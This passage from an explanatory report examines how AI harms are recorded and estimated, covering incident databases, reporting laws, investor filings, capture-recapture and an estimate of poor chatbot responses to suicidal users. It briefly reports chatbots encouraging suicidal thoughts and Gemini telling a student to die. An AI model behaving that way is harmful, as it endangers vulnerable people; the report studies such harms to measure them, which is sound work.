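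Both databases can miss harms first reported in local-language newspapers. Only a few of the AIID's contributors search in languages other than English, and AIM draws on what the OECD calls reputable international outlets. Concentrated searches of one region's press can help, as the AIID's work on the Balkan press showed, but they also make that region look as though it has suddenly become more dangerous.

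Harms spread thinly across a society are hard to record even when journalists write about them. For example, the AIID has an entry for a report that YouTube recommended more content about election fraud to the people most inclined to doubt the election. It isn't clear that any one viewer was harmed, though Paeth and colleagues argue that a system that polarises political debate harms society. The AIID includes such cases, but this entry counts as one incident, the same as a single wrong medical note.

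Companies could fill some of these gaps, since they often know more about a failure than any journalist. The AIID has invited them to respond publicly to incidents and has marked their responses since 2023, but Richards and colleagues found responses to only 5.8% of the incidents added after the initiative began.

### What compulsory reporting adds

A legal duty to report mainly changes the disclosure filter, because the company that knows about a harm no longer chooses whether to disclose it. This can change the count a lot, as California's list of self-driving collisions showed. The new laws that apply to AI in general cover much less. The table summarises them, largely following Mengesha and colleagues.

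| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control | January 2026 |
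| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control | January 2027 |

Article 73 applies from the same dates as the high-risk duties in general. The EU postponed those dates in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Few reports are likely under Article 73 until those duties apply.

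None of the four requires public disclosure of individual incidents. In the EU, reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. The definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that Mengesha and colleagues think anyone using common sense would call serious. As of May 2026, they found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones. They don't expect the current and planned laws to add much to the public data.

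Forecasts of the AIID's incident count should not assume a jump when a reporting law takes effect, because the AIID collects public documents, which exclude confidential reports to regulators. The law would affect the count only if the authorities published information from the reports or a journalist obtained it.

Requiring companies to report incidents also can't produce information they don't have. Paeth and colleagues note that a developer may not know how a customer has modified its model, and that logs can be incomplete, corrupted or deliberately destroyed. A company could also avoid reporting harms by not looking for them. Chincholikar and Chawla cite research from other safety-critical fields in which the number of recorded incidents depended heavily on people's incentives and on whether they could report confidentially or without punishment.

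Voluntary channels can pick up events that a legal duty to report misses, such as near misses and harms below the reporting threshold. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine safety-critical industries and treats compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels as design choices that suit different circumstances. In April 2025, the non-profit MITRE opened a site where companies can confidentially share reports of attacks involving AI, such as voice cloning and tampering with models. These reports may help other companies defend themselves, but outsiders don't get a count of the attacks.

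### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, in public filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They can be held legally liable if the filings are misleading. Two separate studies in 2026 checked whether AI incidents appear in these filings.

Chincholikar and Chawla matched 307 incidents in the AIID to 21 listed companies, then read each company's filings from the following 12 months. Companies identified the incident itself in four cases (1.3%) and mentioned a direct legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, in three more. They tended to mention incidents that had cost a lot of money or led to formal legal action. Zillow, a property company, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving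 subsidiary Cruise. For 278 of the other 300 incidents, the filings contained only general language about AI risk, which matched both the technology and the kind of harm in just 84 cases.

Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents from their larger merged collection to see whether the company had warned investors about that type of harm, either before the incident or in its next regular filing. In half of the cases, the company had not warned them at either point. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%.

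That figure is close to Chincholikar and Chawla's 1.3%, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because both studies include incidents from the AIID and the same few companies dominate both. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents in one study, and those four plus Amazon account for 76% of the 1,901 in the other. Neither study covers private companies, so both leave out OpenAI, which Allmendinger and colleagues linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Both also start from incidents already in a public database, so they can't show how many incidents companies kept secret.

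Companies were much more likely to mention harms that could cost them money. Their filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, compared with 2% of incidents that harmed society at large, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. For example, in November 2024 Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a kind of harm the company had warned investors about. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet mentioned no such risk before or afterwards.

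The size of this gap depends on how finely one sorts the risks. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted them into 24 types. With seven broad categories instead, a warning about inaccurate chatbots would count as a warning about damage to the news media, and the share of societal harms that companies left out would fall from 98% to 58%. The share of system failures they left out would stay at 33%.

This shows that even public, compulsory reports can leave out most known incidents if the threshold for reporting depends on how an incident affects someone other than the victims. The companies did not necessarily break the law, because securities law is concerned with a company's finances, and an incident that seriously harms someone may be financially trivial to a company as large as Alphabet.

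The share of incidents whose type of risk companies never mentioned in their filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues also found 972 cases of a company warning about a type of risk for the first time. Of these first warnings, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT had made AI a constant subject of conversation. Only 6% followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year. Most companies seem to have started warning about AI because everyone was talking about it, so their filings measure salience better than harm.

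## How can the true rate of an AI harm be estimated from incomplete reports?

If news stories, incident databases and company filings each miss most AI harms, the number of recorded cases is weak evidence of how many occurred. A few harms have a nearly complete count, but for most, researchers have to estimate the total from surveys, usage figures and whatever companies choose to publish. Sometimes those sources are so poor that it is best to give no number.

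### Asking a question that has an answer

Mengesha and colleagues start with a fixed question format that asks how many harmful events happened, among whom, given what exposure, and in what period. They call these parts the risk event, subject, opportunity and timeframe, and they took the idea from a format doctors use to frame clinical questions.

The question "How often do chatbots harm suicidal people?" has no single answer because it doesn't specify whether to count people or conversations, or whether a bad reply counts if nobody acts on it. Their version specifies both: Each calendar year, in how many conversations where US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm does the chatbot encourage those thoughts or fail to discourage them?

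A question can also be too narrow. Very few database entries would match a question only about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, but many would come close, such as those about adults who died or teenagers who survived. Mengesha and colleagues treat a large number of near matches as a sign that the question should be broader.

Calculating the rate for each period requires two estimates, one of the number of harmful events and one of the exposure. The rate is only as reliable as the weaker estimate. For example, an exact count of car accidents is of limited use if the number of miles driven is a guess.

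### Counting cases and asking people

The best evidence of a harm's true rate is a direct count from a source that has to record every event, along with a known amount of exposure, such as miles driven. Almost no AI harm has both. US crash reports for self-driving cars come close, but researchers still have to estimate the miles.

When nobody keeps a full count, a survey can ask a random sample of people whether the harm happened to them. This reaches victims who never complained, but it only works for common harms. In a sample of 2,000 people, about 100 will have experienced a harm that affects 5% of the population, but probably none will have experienced one that affects 1 in 100,000. Mengesha and colleagues think sexual deepfakes made without the victim's consent are now common enough for surveys to measure.

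Surveys can also show what share of victims report a harm. Research cited by the US Federal Trade Commission found that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud, or about one in 20, complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. In 2025, the FBI received about 62,000 complaints about a kind of cryptocurrency investment fraud that it associates with AI-generated media. Mengesha and colleagues multiply this number by 20 to estimate 1.24 million victims.

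That figure is very uncertain. The surveys behind the 4.8% date from 2005 to 2017 and covered consumer fraud in general, and someone who has lost their savings is presumably more likely to complain than someone who overpaid for diet pills. It is also unclear how many of the 62,000 complaints involved AI. Only about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that year mentioned it, and multiplying those by 20 gives 88,000 victims, about a fourteenth of the estimate based on all 62,000.

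A company that runs a chatbot has an advantage over any survey because it can search the conversations and knows how many there were. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

Such figures depend on software that flags conversations, and when the software is looking for something rare, small errors can change the estimate a lot. If it caught all of the 0.15% and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, it would flag about 0.25% of users, overstating the true number by two-thirds. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change its numbers, and outsiders can't check the numbers.

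### Combining partial figures: chatbots and self-harm

No source fully answers the question about chatbots and suicidal users, so Mengesha and colleagues combined several proxy measures. The table shows the databases' contents and the result of the calculation.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Distinct cases among the OECD entries | 1 | 3 |
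| People harmed in those cases | 1 | 4 |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated poor responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Poor responses per 100 relevant conversations | 60 | 33 |

The estimate of US chatbot users starts with the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them are in the United States. ChatGPT's share of visits to the main AI sites fell from roughly 75% to 60% over the period, so the estimate is scaled up to include other chatbots. This gives about 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.

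They then assumed that 0.15% of those users had a relevant conversation each week, or about 51,000 people a week in January 2024 and 365,000 in December 2025. From OpenAI's test results, they estimated that the chatbot responded badly 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They added up the months to get the totals in the table.

Every step involves an assumption. The 243 million weekly users are nearly as many as the 249 million American adults who use the internet, so the figure probably double-counts people who use two chatbots. The 0.15% comes from a single estimate published in October 2025, and the calculation applies it to every week since January 2024, to American users, and to chatbots other than the one it covered. Google had published no such figure for Gemini by May 2026. Companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers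 and tend to agree with the user, may have a very different rate.

The 0.15% figure also covers only users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the question is about the larger group of people seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. And because the figure counts users rather than conversations, the calculation has to assume one relevant conversation per user per week, even for someone who talks to a chatbot about suicide every night.

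If these errors stayed about the same size throughout, the trend from 2024 to 2025 would hold even if the totals were several times too high or too low.

The assumed share of poor responses is the weakest part of the calculation. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, and it says the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Ordinary conversations probably went better, so 60% is likely too high. If the true shares were a tenth of those assumed, there would have been 240,000 poor responses in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025.

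The apparent improvement also comes entirely from the test results. Dividing the poor responses by the relevant conversations cancels out the number of users and leaves the assumed share of poor responses, averaged over the year. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation is therefore OpenAI's assessment of its own models, applied to the entire industry.

Another result from OpenAI suggests a smaller improvement. Mental health experts rated answers to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the newest model than from GPT-4o, the model most users had before August 2025. The calculation assumes an 87% fall, from 60% to 8%. With a 52% fall from August onwards, there would have been a little over 5 million poor responses in 2025, or just over 40% of relevant conversations. That is still lower than 60%, so the direction of the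 trend doesn't change.

Annual totals also hide the rise and fall within 2025. With the same inputs and steady growth in users, the number of poor responses peaks at about 650,000 in July and falls to about 125,000 in December, about the same as in January 2024. A forecast for 2026 based on the annual totals would predict more poor responses than in 2025, while one based on the last few months might predict far fewer. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

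#### How sure is the trend?

Relevant conversations tripled and poor responses grew by a factor of 1.7, so poor responses per conversation fell to about 0.57 (1.7/3) of their earlier level. The paper prints this as "3/1.7 = 0.55", which inverts the fraction and differs slightly because of rounding. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion.

Mengesha and colleagues label this pattern, with exposure rising and harm per exposure falling, "mitigating". If both rise, the harm is "escalating". If exposure falls but harm per exposure rises, it is "concentrating", and if both fall, it is "receding". A harm is "unclassifiable" when the trends are too uncertain or too flat to show a clear direction. The labels describe the direction of the trends, not the size of the harm.

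The analysis allowed for error by treating each estimate of poor responses as probably within a factor of two of the truth, and each estimate of conversations as probably within a factor of 1.5. A computer then drew thousands of random combinations from those ranges. The resulting weights were 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

The 58.6% includes a penalty for doubt about the direction of change, so it is not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation. With the same inputs, harm per conversation falls by more than a few percent in about 82% of the random draws and rises by more than that in about 14%. The method subtracts the second share from the first and divides only the remaining 68% between "mitigating" and "escalating". A forecaster who wants the probability that chatbots became safer should start from the 82% and lower it,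 because the factors of two and 1.5 were rough guesses and the trend is based on one company's tests.

#### Why poor responses and not deaths?

Researchers can define poor chatbot responses and, with access to the conversations, count them. To count the deaths that chatbots caused, they would have to know who died, whether each person had used a chatbot, what it told them and whether they would have lived otherwise, and nobody has that information for more than a handful of people.

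The four people in the OECD's 2025 cases came to serious harm, while most of the 4 million poor responses may have had no lasting effect. Dividing four by 4 million therefore doesn't show that the monitor catches one harm in a million. A minimum of four also doesn't narrow an estimate in the millions. Estimating the number of deaths requires knowing how often a poor response leads to one, and no published figure exists for that.

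### Expert ranges and declining to estimate

For some harms, even a rough calculation like the chatbot one is impossible. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many Americans police wrongly arrest because facial recognition software misidentifies them. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases in 2024, and the matching entries in the AI Incident Database for that year implied between 15 and 71 cases. Seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 searches over several years, but state and local police do most of this work, and nobody adds up their searches.

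The next step would be to ask specialists, such as defence lawyers and police trainers, for a plausible range. If the specialists couldn't agree, or if the top of their range were more than 100 times the bottom, Mengesha and colleagues would decline to give an estimate. They would accept a range of 20 to 1,500 wrongful arrests a year, but not one of 20 to 5,000. They didn't convene a panel for this question, so they left it unclassified. Experts, like the public, can judge by the cases they have heard of, so a narrow range may only mean that they have all read about the same arrests.

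They also declined to estimate a trend in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. In data collected by the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at such firms fell from 117 to 50 between one year and the next, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's breaches were at firms of unknown size, and different organisations contribute data each year, so the fall may not be real. The number of attempted attacks is even harder to measure, because attackers don't announce them and companies rarely report the ones that fail.

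*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, states that none of its counts measures how common such failures are or how risky one company's products are compared with another's. The largest block of records came from a single research site. Companies that disclose their failures openly also have more entries than those that don't, so a ranking based on these records could make the most open company look the most dangerous. A whole malware campaign counts as one record, however many victims it had.

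### Using the overlap between two lists

If two groups separately collect cases of the same harm, the overlap between their lists can show roughly how many cases both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch, tag and release some fish, then see what share of a second catch has tags.

Suppose one group has a list of 80 patients harmed by false sentences in AI-written medical notes, another has a list of 60, and 24 patients are on both (all invented numbers). The first list contains 24 of the second list's 60 patients, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all such patients, then its 80 patients are 40% of the total, which must be 200:

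**estimated total = cases on list A × cases on list B ÷ cases on both = 80 × 60 ÷ 24 = 200**

Together the two lists contain 116 different patients, so an estimated 84 are on neither. Even if every assumption held, chance could put the estimated total anywhere from about 150 to 250.

The most important assumption is that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Lists built from the same newspapers violate this assumption. Suppose there are 200 patients, but newspapers covered only 100 of them, and both groups collected their cases from newspapers. Lists of 80 and 60 drawn separately from those 100 patients would share about 48, so the formula would give 80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100, the number of patients the newspapers covered. The estimate would miss the other 100 because they could never appear on either list.

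The estimate is also too low when some cases are much easier to find than others, even if the lists are independent. For example, there might be 100 dramatic cases, each with a 70% chance of appearing on each list, and 100 quiet cases, each with a 10% chance. Each list would contain about 80 cases, and about 50 would be on both, nearly all of them dramatic. The formula would give a total of 128 instead of 200. Doing the calculation separately for dramatic and quiet cases fixes this in theory, but the lists would share only about one quiet case, far too few for a reliable estimate.

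Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the person comparing the lists missed 8 of the 24 shared patients because the lists described them differently, the overlap would drop to 16 and the estimate would rise to 300. Different standards for what counts as a case have a similar effect. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) warns that reviewers classify AI incidents differently, so an event may be missing from a database because a reviewer rejected it.

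No published study appears to have applied capture-recapture to AI incidents, although Mengesha and colleagues cite the method. The main incident databases, which Allmendinger and colleagues have already merged, all rely mainly on the news, so an estimate from them would mostly show how many AI harms reach the news. A better pair of lists would draw on different sources, such as news reports and hospital records, or court filings and insurance claims.

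Researchers have used the method on other events that governments don't fully record. HRDAG's *All is Not Lost with Incomplete Datasets* describes how statisticians use it to estimate how many victims of violence went unrecorded. In *No News Is Good News*, Hendrix and Salehyan (2015) compared reports of conflict in Africa from two news agencies, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse. They estimated that the agencies together captured about 76% of events and missed far fewer of the significant ones. The true share may be lower, since both agencies are likely to miss events in the same remote villages.

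*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) estimates how many fatal incidents occurred at sea between 2014 and 2025, including those that went unrecorded. It uses 1,562 recorded incidents and data on which of four kinds of source reported each one: international organisations, governments, charities and the media. The model allows for sources that depend on one another, as when a newspaper copies a coastguard's press release, and for deadlier incidents being easier to detect. The estimated total is 2,200 to 2,591 fatal incidents, so the records contain 60% to 71% of them. The records contain a larger share of the deaths, 66% to 85%, because the missing incidents tend to involve fewer deaths.

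All four kinds of source came from one database, whose staff may not have recorded every source that covered an incident. Zens and Sigman acknowledge that this could bias their results. Treating the articles attached to an entry in the AI Incident Database as separate lists would create the same problem, because contributors often stop after submitting one or two articles.

### What drug safety learned from voluntary reports

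Doctors in many countries can report suspected drug side effects to a national register, but they usually don't have to. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had measured what share of side effects these registers miss. In each study, researchers had looked intensively for side effects in a hospital or general practice, then checked how many had reached the register. In the median study, 94% had not.

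The studies varied too widely to justify multiplying every voluntary count by 17, the factor implied by a reporting rate of about 6%. In the middle half of the studies, 2% to 18% of side effects reached the register, so 100 reports could stand for anything from about 560 to 5,000 cases. A correction factor from one drug, hospital or country may be badly wrong for another, and one from medicine could be even worse for AI.

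Even serious side effects mostly went unreported. In the general practice studies that compared serious side effects with all side effects, under-reporting was 80% for the serious ones and 95% overall. In the hospital studies, it stayed at 95% even for serious ones. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* reports that doctors in Canada treated 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin detach, over six years. Only 4% of those cases reached the national register.

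Severity made a bigger difference in the two news agencies' coverage of African conflicts, probably because journalists look for severe events, while reporting a severe case adds to a busy doctor's paperwork. A database of AI harms built from news may therefore include most of the deaths that people connect to AI, while a voluntary reporting scheme for hospitals or companies might miss most of them. Mengesha and colleagues list drug-safety registers among the sources strong enough to use directly, but the voluntary registers seem too incomplete for that.

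Publicity also increases voluntary reports, because people who have just read about a side effect are more likely to recognise and report it. Drug-safety specialists call this stimulated reporting. News about lawsuits could similarly explain part of the 2025 jump in database entries about chatbots and self-harm.

A count of reports needs a denominator, such as how much a product is used, even when nothing has prompted extra reports. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, serious side effects reported to the US Food and Drug Administration rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times as fast as outpatient prescriptions. Growth in prescriptions therefore explains only part of the rise, and greater willingness to report could explain some of the rest.

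*Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) measured under-reporting for two kinds of eye drops. It compared the number of voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number of side effects per 10,000 daily doses used in a study that actively followed patients. The denominators differ slightly because people don't use every bottle they buy. Counting AI subscriptions has a similar problem, since many subscribers hardly use the service.

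The approach would suit AI systems that leave records. A clinic could check 1,000 randomly chosen AI-written notes against recordings of the appointments. If 20 notes contained a false statement and a patient had complained about one of them, the clinic could estimate the occurrence rate reasonably well (2%) but the reporting probability only very roughly (5%).

### Comparing the growth of incidents and usage

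Road safety experts can divide deaths by miles driven. Appendix 1 of *Underwriting the Agent Economy* attempts something similar for the most capable general-purpose AI systems by checking whether incidents or usage grew faster between 2023 and 2025. It doesn't estimate incidents per use, because the available figures measure such different things.

The paper's lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the AI insurance company that produced the analysis. It has an interest in persuading other insurers that AI risks can be measured and priced. The paper has many co-authors from universities, insurers and AI companies, but it says they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

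The incident index averages four series, each set to 1 in 2023 where data for that year exist:

- entries in the AI Incident Database about generative or frontier AI
- a combination of OpenAI's content removals, the notices it received under an EU law and its reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children
- a combination of Anthropic's account bans and its reports to the same centre
- lawsuits about generative or frontier AI, of which there were 173 over the three years

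The usage index combines monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that AI models processed, and what businesses spent on access to the models. Business spending counts twice, to balance the consumer figures.

From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index to 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of usage fell to 19.6% of their 2023 level. Leaving out one series at a time gave results from 11.2% to 30.9%. Leaving out two at a time, incidents per unit of usage still fell over the period in 35 of the 36 possible combinations.

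The one version that rose left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, so it counted incidents only from company figures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* attributes the rise partly to missing company data for 2023, which is reasonable, but the fall in the other versions still depends on including at least one of the two public records. The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%.

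Leaving out one series at a time shows whether the result depends on that series, but it can't reveal a bias that several series share. The main public series share an obvious bias, because their reports don't keep up with growth in usage. The AI Incident Database relies on a small number of people to submit and edit reports, and they can't process 19 times as many just because usage has grown 19-fold. Lawsuits are also delayed, and a harm in 2025 may not lead to one until 2027. Recorded incidents per unit of usage could therefore have fallen a long way even if AI had become no safer. For this bias to explain the whole decline, the chance that a harm showed up in the index would have to have dropped by about 80% in two years, which is a large drop but a possible one.

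The incident index also counts things that aren't failures of AI, such as copyright lawsuits over training data and account bans, many of which prevent harm. A rise in bans may mean that a company is catching more of the people who misuse its product. According to the appendix, this problem makes the fall in the ratio more convincing, because better detection inflates the number of incidents.

Some of the usage figures are also inflated. Newer models often generate a lot of hidden text while working through a problem, which raises the amount of data processed without a matching rise in requests. Google's search engine adds AI answers to searches by people who didn't ask for them. Both make usage appear to grow faster than people's exposure to AI, which lowers the ratio.

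*Underwriting the Agent Economy* acknowledges that three annual figures can't establish a statistically significant trend, and that businesses have reason to hide their AI failures. It still concludes that usage is growing much faster than incidents. The evidence supports this well for recorded incidents, but not for unrecorded ones. The ratio of incidents to usage also gives every incident the same weight, although according to the paper the worst ones are becoming more serious, from a refund policy that a chatbot invented in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

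## How is the gap between attention and occurrence calculated?

Calculating the gap requires a measure of attention as well as an estimate of how often a harm occurs. The usual measures of attention all also reflect something other than attention, although it seems easier to measure than occurrence because news archives and search engines keep records of it.

### Ways to measure attention

The simplest measure of attention is the number of news stories about a harm. This number rises when the harm becomes more common, when journalists become more interested in it, or when newspapers publish more about AI in general. If fifty newspapers reprint one agency report, it may count as fifty stories even though only one journalist investigated the harm.

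Dividing the number of stories about AI harm by the total number of AI news stories removes the effect of overall growth in AI news. In the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), entries in the organisation's monitor, AIM, rise from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025. Over the same period, stories about harm became a slightly smaller share of AI news, so AI news as a whole must have grown more than 3.5-fold. Despite the smaller share, people had many more chances to read about an AI harm in 2025 than in 2022.

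AIM's share also doesn't account for how big each story was. The OECD calculates it as a percentage of AI events, where an event is a group of articles about the same occurrence, so a scandal that stays on front pages for days counts the same as a mishap with three short articles. The share reflects how many different harms reach the news, but it is a poor measure of how much people read about each one.

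Harm stories are only 1% to 3% of AI events, so a small error rate in the classifying software can change the measured share a lot, as it can with OpenAI's estimate of how many users are suicidal. AIM's switch to a new method in November 2024 could therefore explain some of the change between 2022 and 2025.

An advantage of web search data is that people choose the subject themselves, but the data don't show why they searched. Someone who searches for "deepfake" may be worried about deepfakes, writing an essay about them or trying to make one. Google Trends, Google's public tool for search data, also shows a term's relative popularity on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of the number of searches. The line for a term can therefore fall while more people search for it, if other searches grow faster.

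Social media posts show what people choose to repeat, but a few very active users and automated accounts can write a large share of them. A count of posts also combines people alarmed by a story with people making fun of it. Pollsters avoid that problem by asking people directly, though opinion polls mostly measure worry.

Some researchers use the reports in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as a sample of journalism. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) grouped the reports by subject in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, a student project without peer review. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of robots then declined sharply, while self-driving cars remained a clear group in every period. The number of reports dipped in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, but Chen and colleagues attributed this to a limitation in data collection, so the dip doesn't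 show that journalists lost interest in AI harms.

### Which AI risks get covered

The OECD study sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes gained a larger share of coverage over time, some came and went, and some declined. When coverage of a theme comes in bursts, measured attention depends heavily on which months the researcher picks, so averaging over several years is safer than comparing two short periods.

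A theme's share of AIM entries can fall without a drop in the number of entries about it. Because AIM's total grew 3.5-fold between 2022 and 2025, a theme could have lost up to 72% of its share over that period before its number of entries fell.

Coverage also varies by country. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected English-language articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to summarise the negative effects of AI described in each article and sort them into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks that researchers have described. At least one negative effect appeared in 12,385 articles, and the table shows what percentage of these covered each of three categories.

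| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |

Socioeconomic and environmental harm got the most coverage of the three in the United States and South Africa, while malicious use got the most in the other four countries. A researcher who compares attention in American newspapers with harms worldwide could find a gap that exists only because the newspapers are American.

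American outlets' coverage also differs by political leaning. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets, compared with 36.2% from left-leaning ones, and discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1%, compared with 24.9%. These percentages don't show that the right worries more about the same harms, because two outlets can give a category equal attention while covering entirely different harms. On discrimination, for example, right-leaning outlets wrote about Google's Gemini drawing the American founding fathers as people of colour, while left-leaning ones wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and about police arresting a pregnant woman because of a false facial recognition match.

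These percentages are less precise than they look because Allaham and colleagues could retrieve the text of only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they found. Many of the others were behind paywalls or no longer online, so the sample favours free websites. Only 5.8% of the American articles, about 460, came from right-leaning outlets.

The choice of categories can change which risk seems to get the most attention. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), an earlier study by the same three researchers, covered 27 countries over the same months, using six categories of its own. Societal risks got the most coverage, existential risks ranked fifth and environmental risks came last. Environmental harm can therefore look neglected by the press in that study, yet in the six-country study it belongs to the category with the most coverage overall, because the MIT categories group it with inequality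 and jobs.

### The attention ratio

The attention ratio compares a harm's share of coverage with its share of occurrences, within the same set of harms:

**attention ratio = share of coverage ÷ share of occurrences**

If a harm gets 20% of the coverage and makes up 5% of the occurrences, its ratio is 4. A ratio of 1 means the harm gets coverage in proportion to how often it happens. It doesn't mean the total amount of coverage is right, because doubling the coverage of every harm would leave all the ratios unchanged.

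Under-coverage always gives a ratio between 0 and 1, while over-coverage can give a ratio in the thousands. Taking the logarithm puts equal distortions in opposite directions equally far from zero. In base 2, for example, a ratio of 4 becomes +2 and a ratio of ¼ becomes −2. These logarithms average 0, whereas the ratios themselves average about 2.1, which makes coverage look excessive overall.

Neither version works when a count is zero. A harm with no coverage has a ratio of 0, which has no logarithm, and a harm that has never occurred has no ratio because the formula would divide by zero. The attention ratio therefore can't show whether people talk too much about AI causing human extinction.

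*The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, compares the risks that developers mention in their models' documentation, the risks that researchers have collected in the MIT repository, and 869 incidents in the AIID. It sorts all three into the same seven categories. The table shows five of these categories as a real example, with ratios calculated from the published percentages.

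| Kind of risk | Developers | Researchers | AIID incidents | Developers' ratio | Researchers' ratio | Researchers' ratio, log base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% | 0.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% | 0.4 | 1.5 | +0.6 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% | under 0.5 | 4.5 | +2.2 |
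| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% | 0.3 | 3.5 | +1.8 |

Most of the developers' mentions fell into the two remaining categories. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of their mentions and 27% of incidents, a ratio of 1.6. System failures and limitations made up 37% of their mentions and 24% of incidents, a ratio of 1.5. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use and misinformation, which are hard to anticipate because they depend on how people behave.

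The developers' figures partly reflect copying. Of the 64,116 model descriptions with a section on risks, 52,983 left the template's request for information unanswered. The rest contained 37,401 mentions of risks, of which 2,863 remained after removing duplicates. A developer who adapts someone else's model and keeps its documentation adds to the count even if they never thought about the risks.

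A more serious problem is that the AIID's incidents come mostly from the news, so these ratios compare what researchers write about with what journalists write about, not with how often harms occur. The ratio of 4.5 for socioeconomic and environmental harm could therefore be misleading. If such harms were about a fifth as likely to be recorded as other harms, they would make up about 18% of occurrences, the same as their share of researchers' attention. Rao and colleagues also consider the researchers' focus justified, because harms to a whole society develop slowly and are difficult to trace.

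Calculating a ratio for news coverage requires rescaling the percentages, because an article can cover several kinds of risk. The five most covered categories in the United States already add up to 128%. Rescaling all seven categories to add up to 100% lowers the share for socioeconomic and environmental harm from 37% to roughly a quarter. Dividing that by the category's 4% share of AIID incidents gives a ratio of 6 or 7. Much of this coverage is probably about general trends, such as the effect of AI on jobs, which lead to articles but not to a specific incident to record.

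### Comparing growth instead of levels

Often nobody knows a harm's share of occurrences well enough to calculate the ratio. It may still be possible to find out whether attention is growing faster than the harm:

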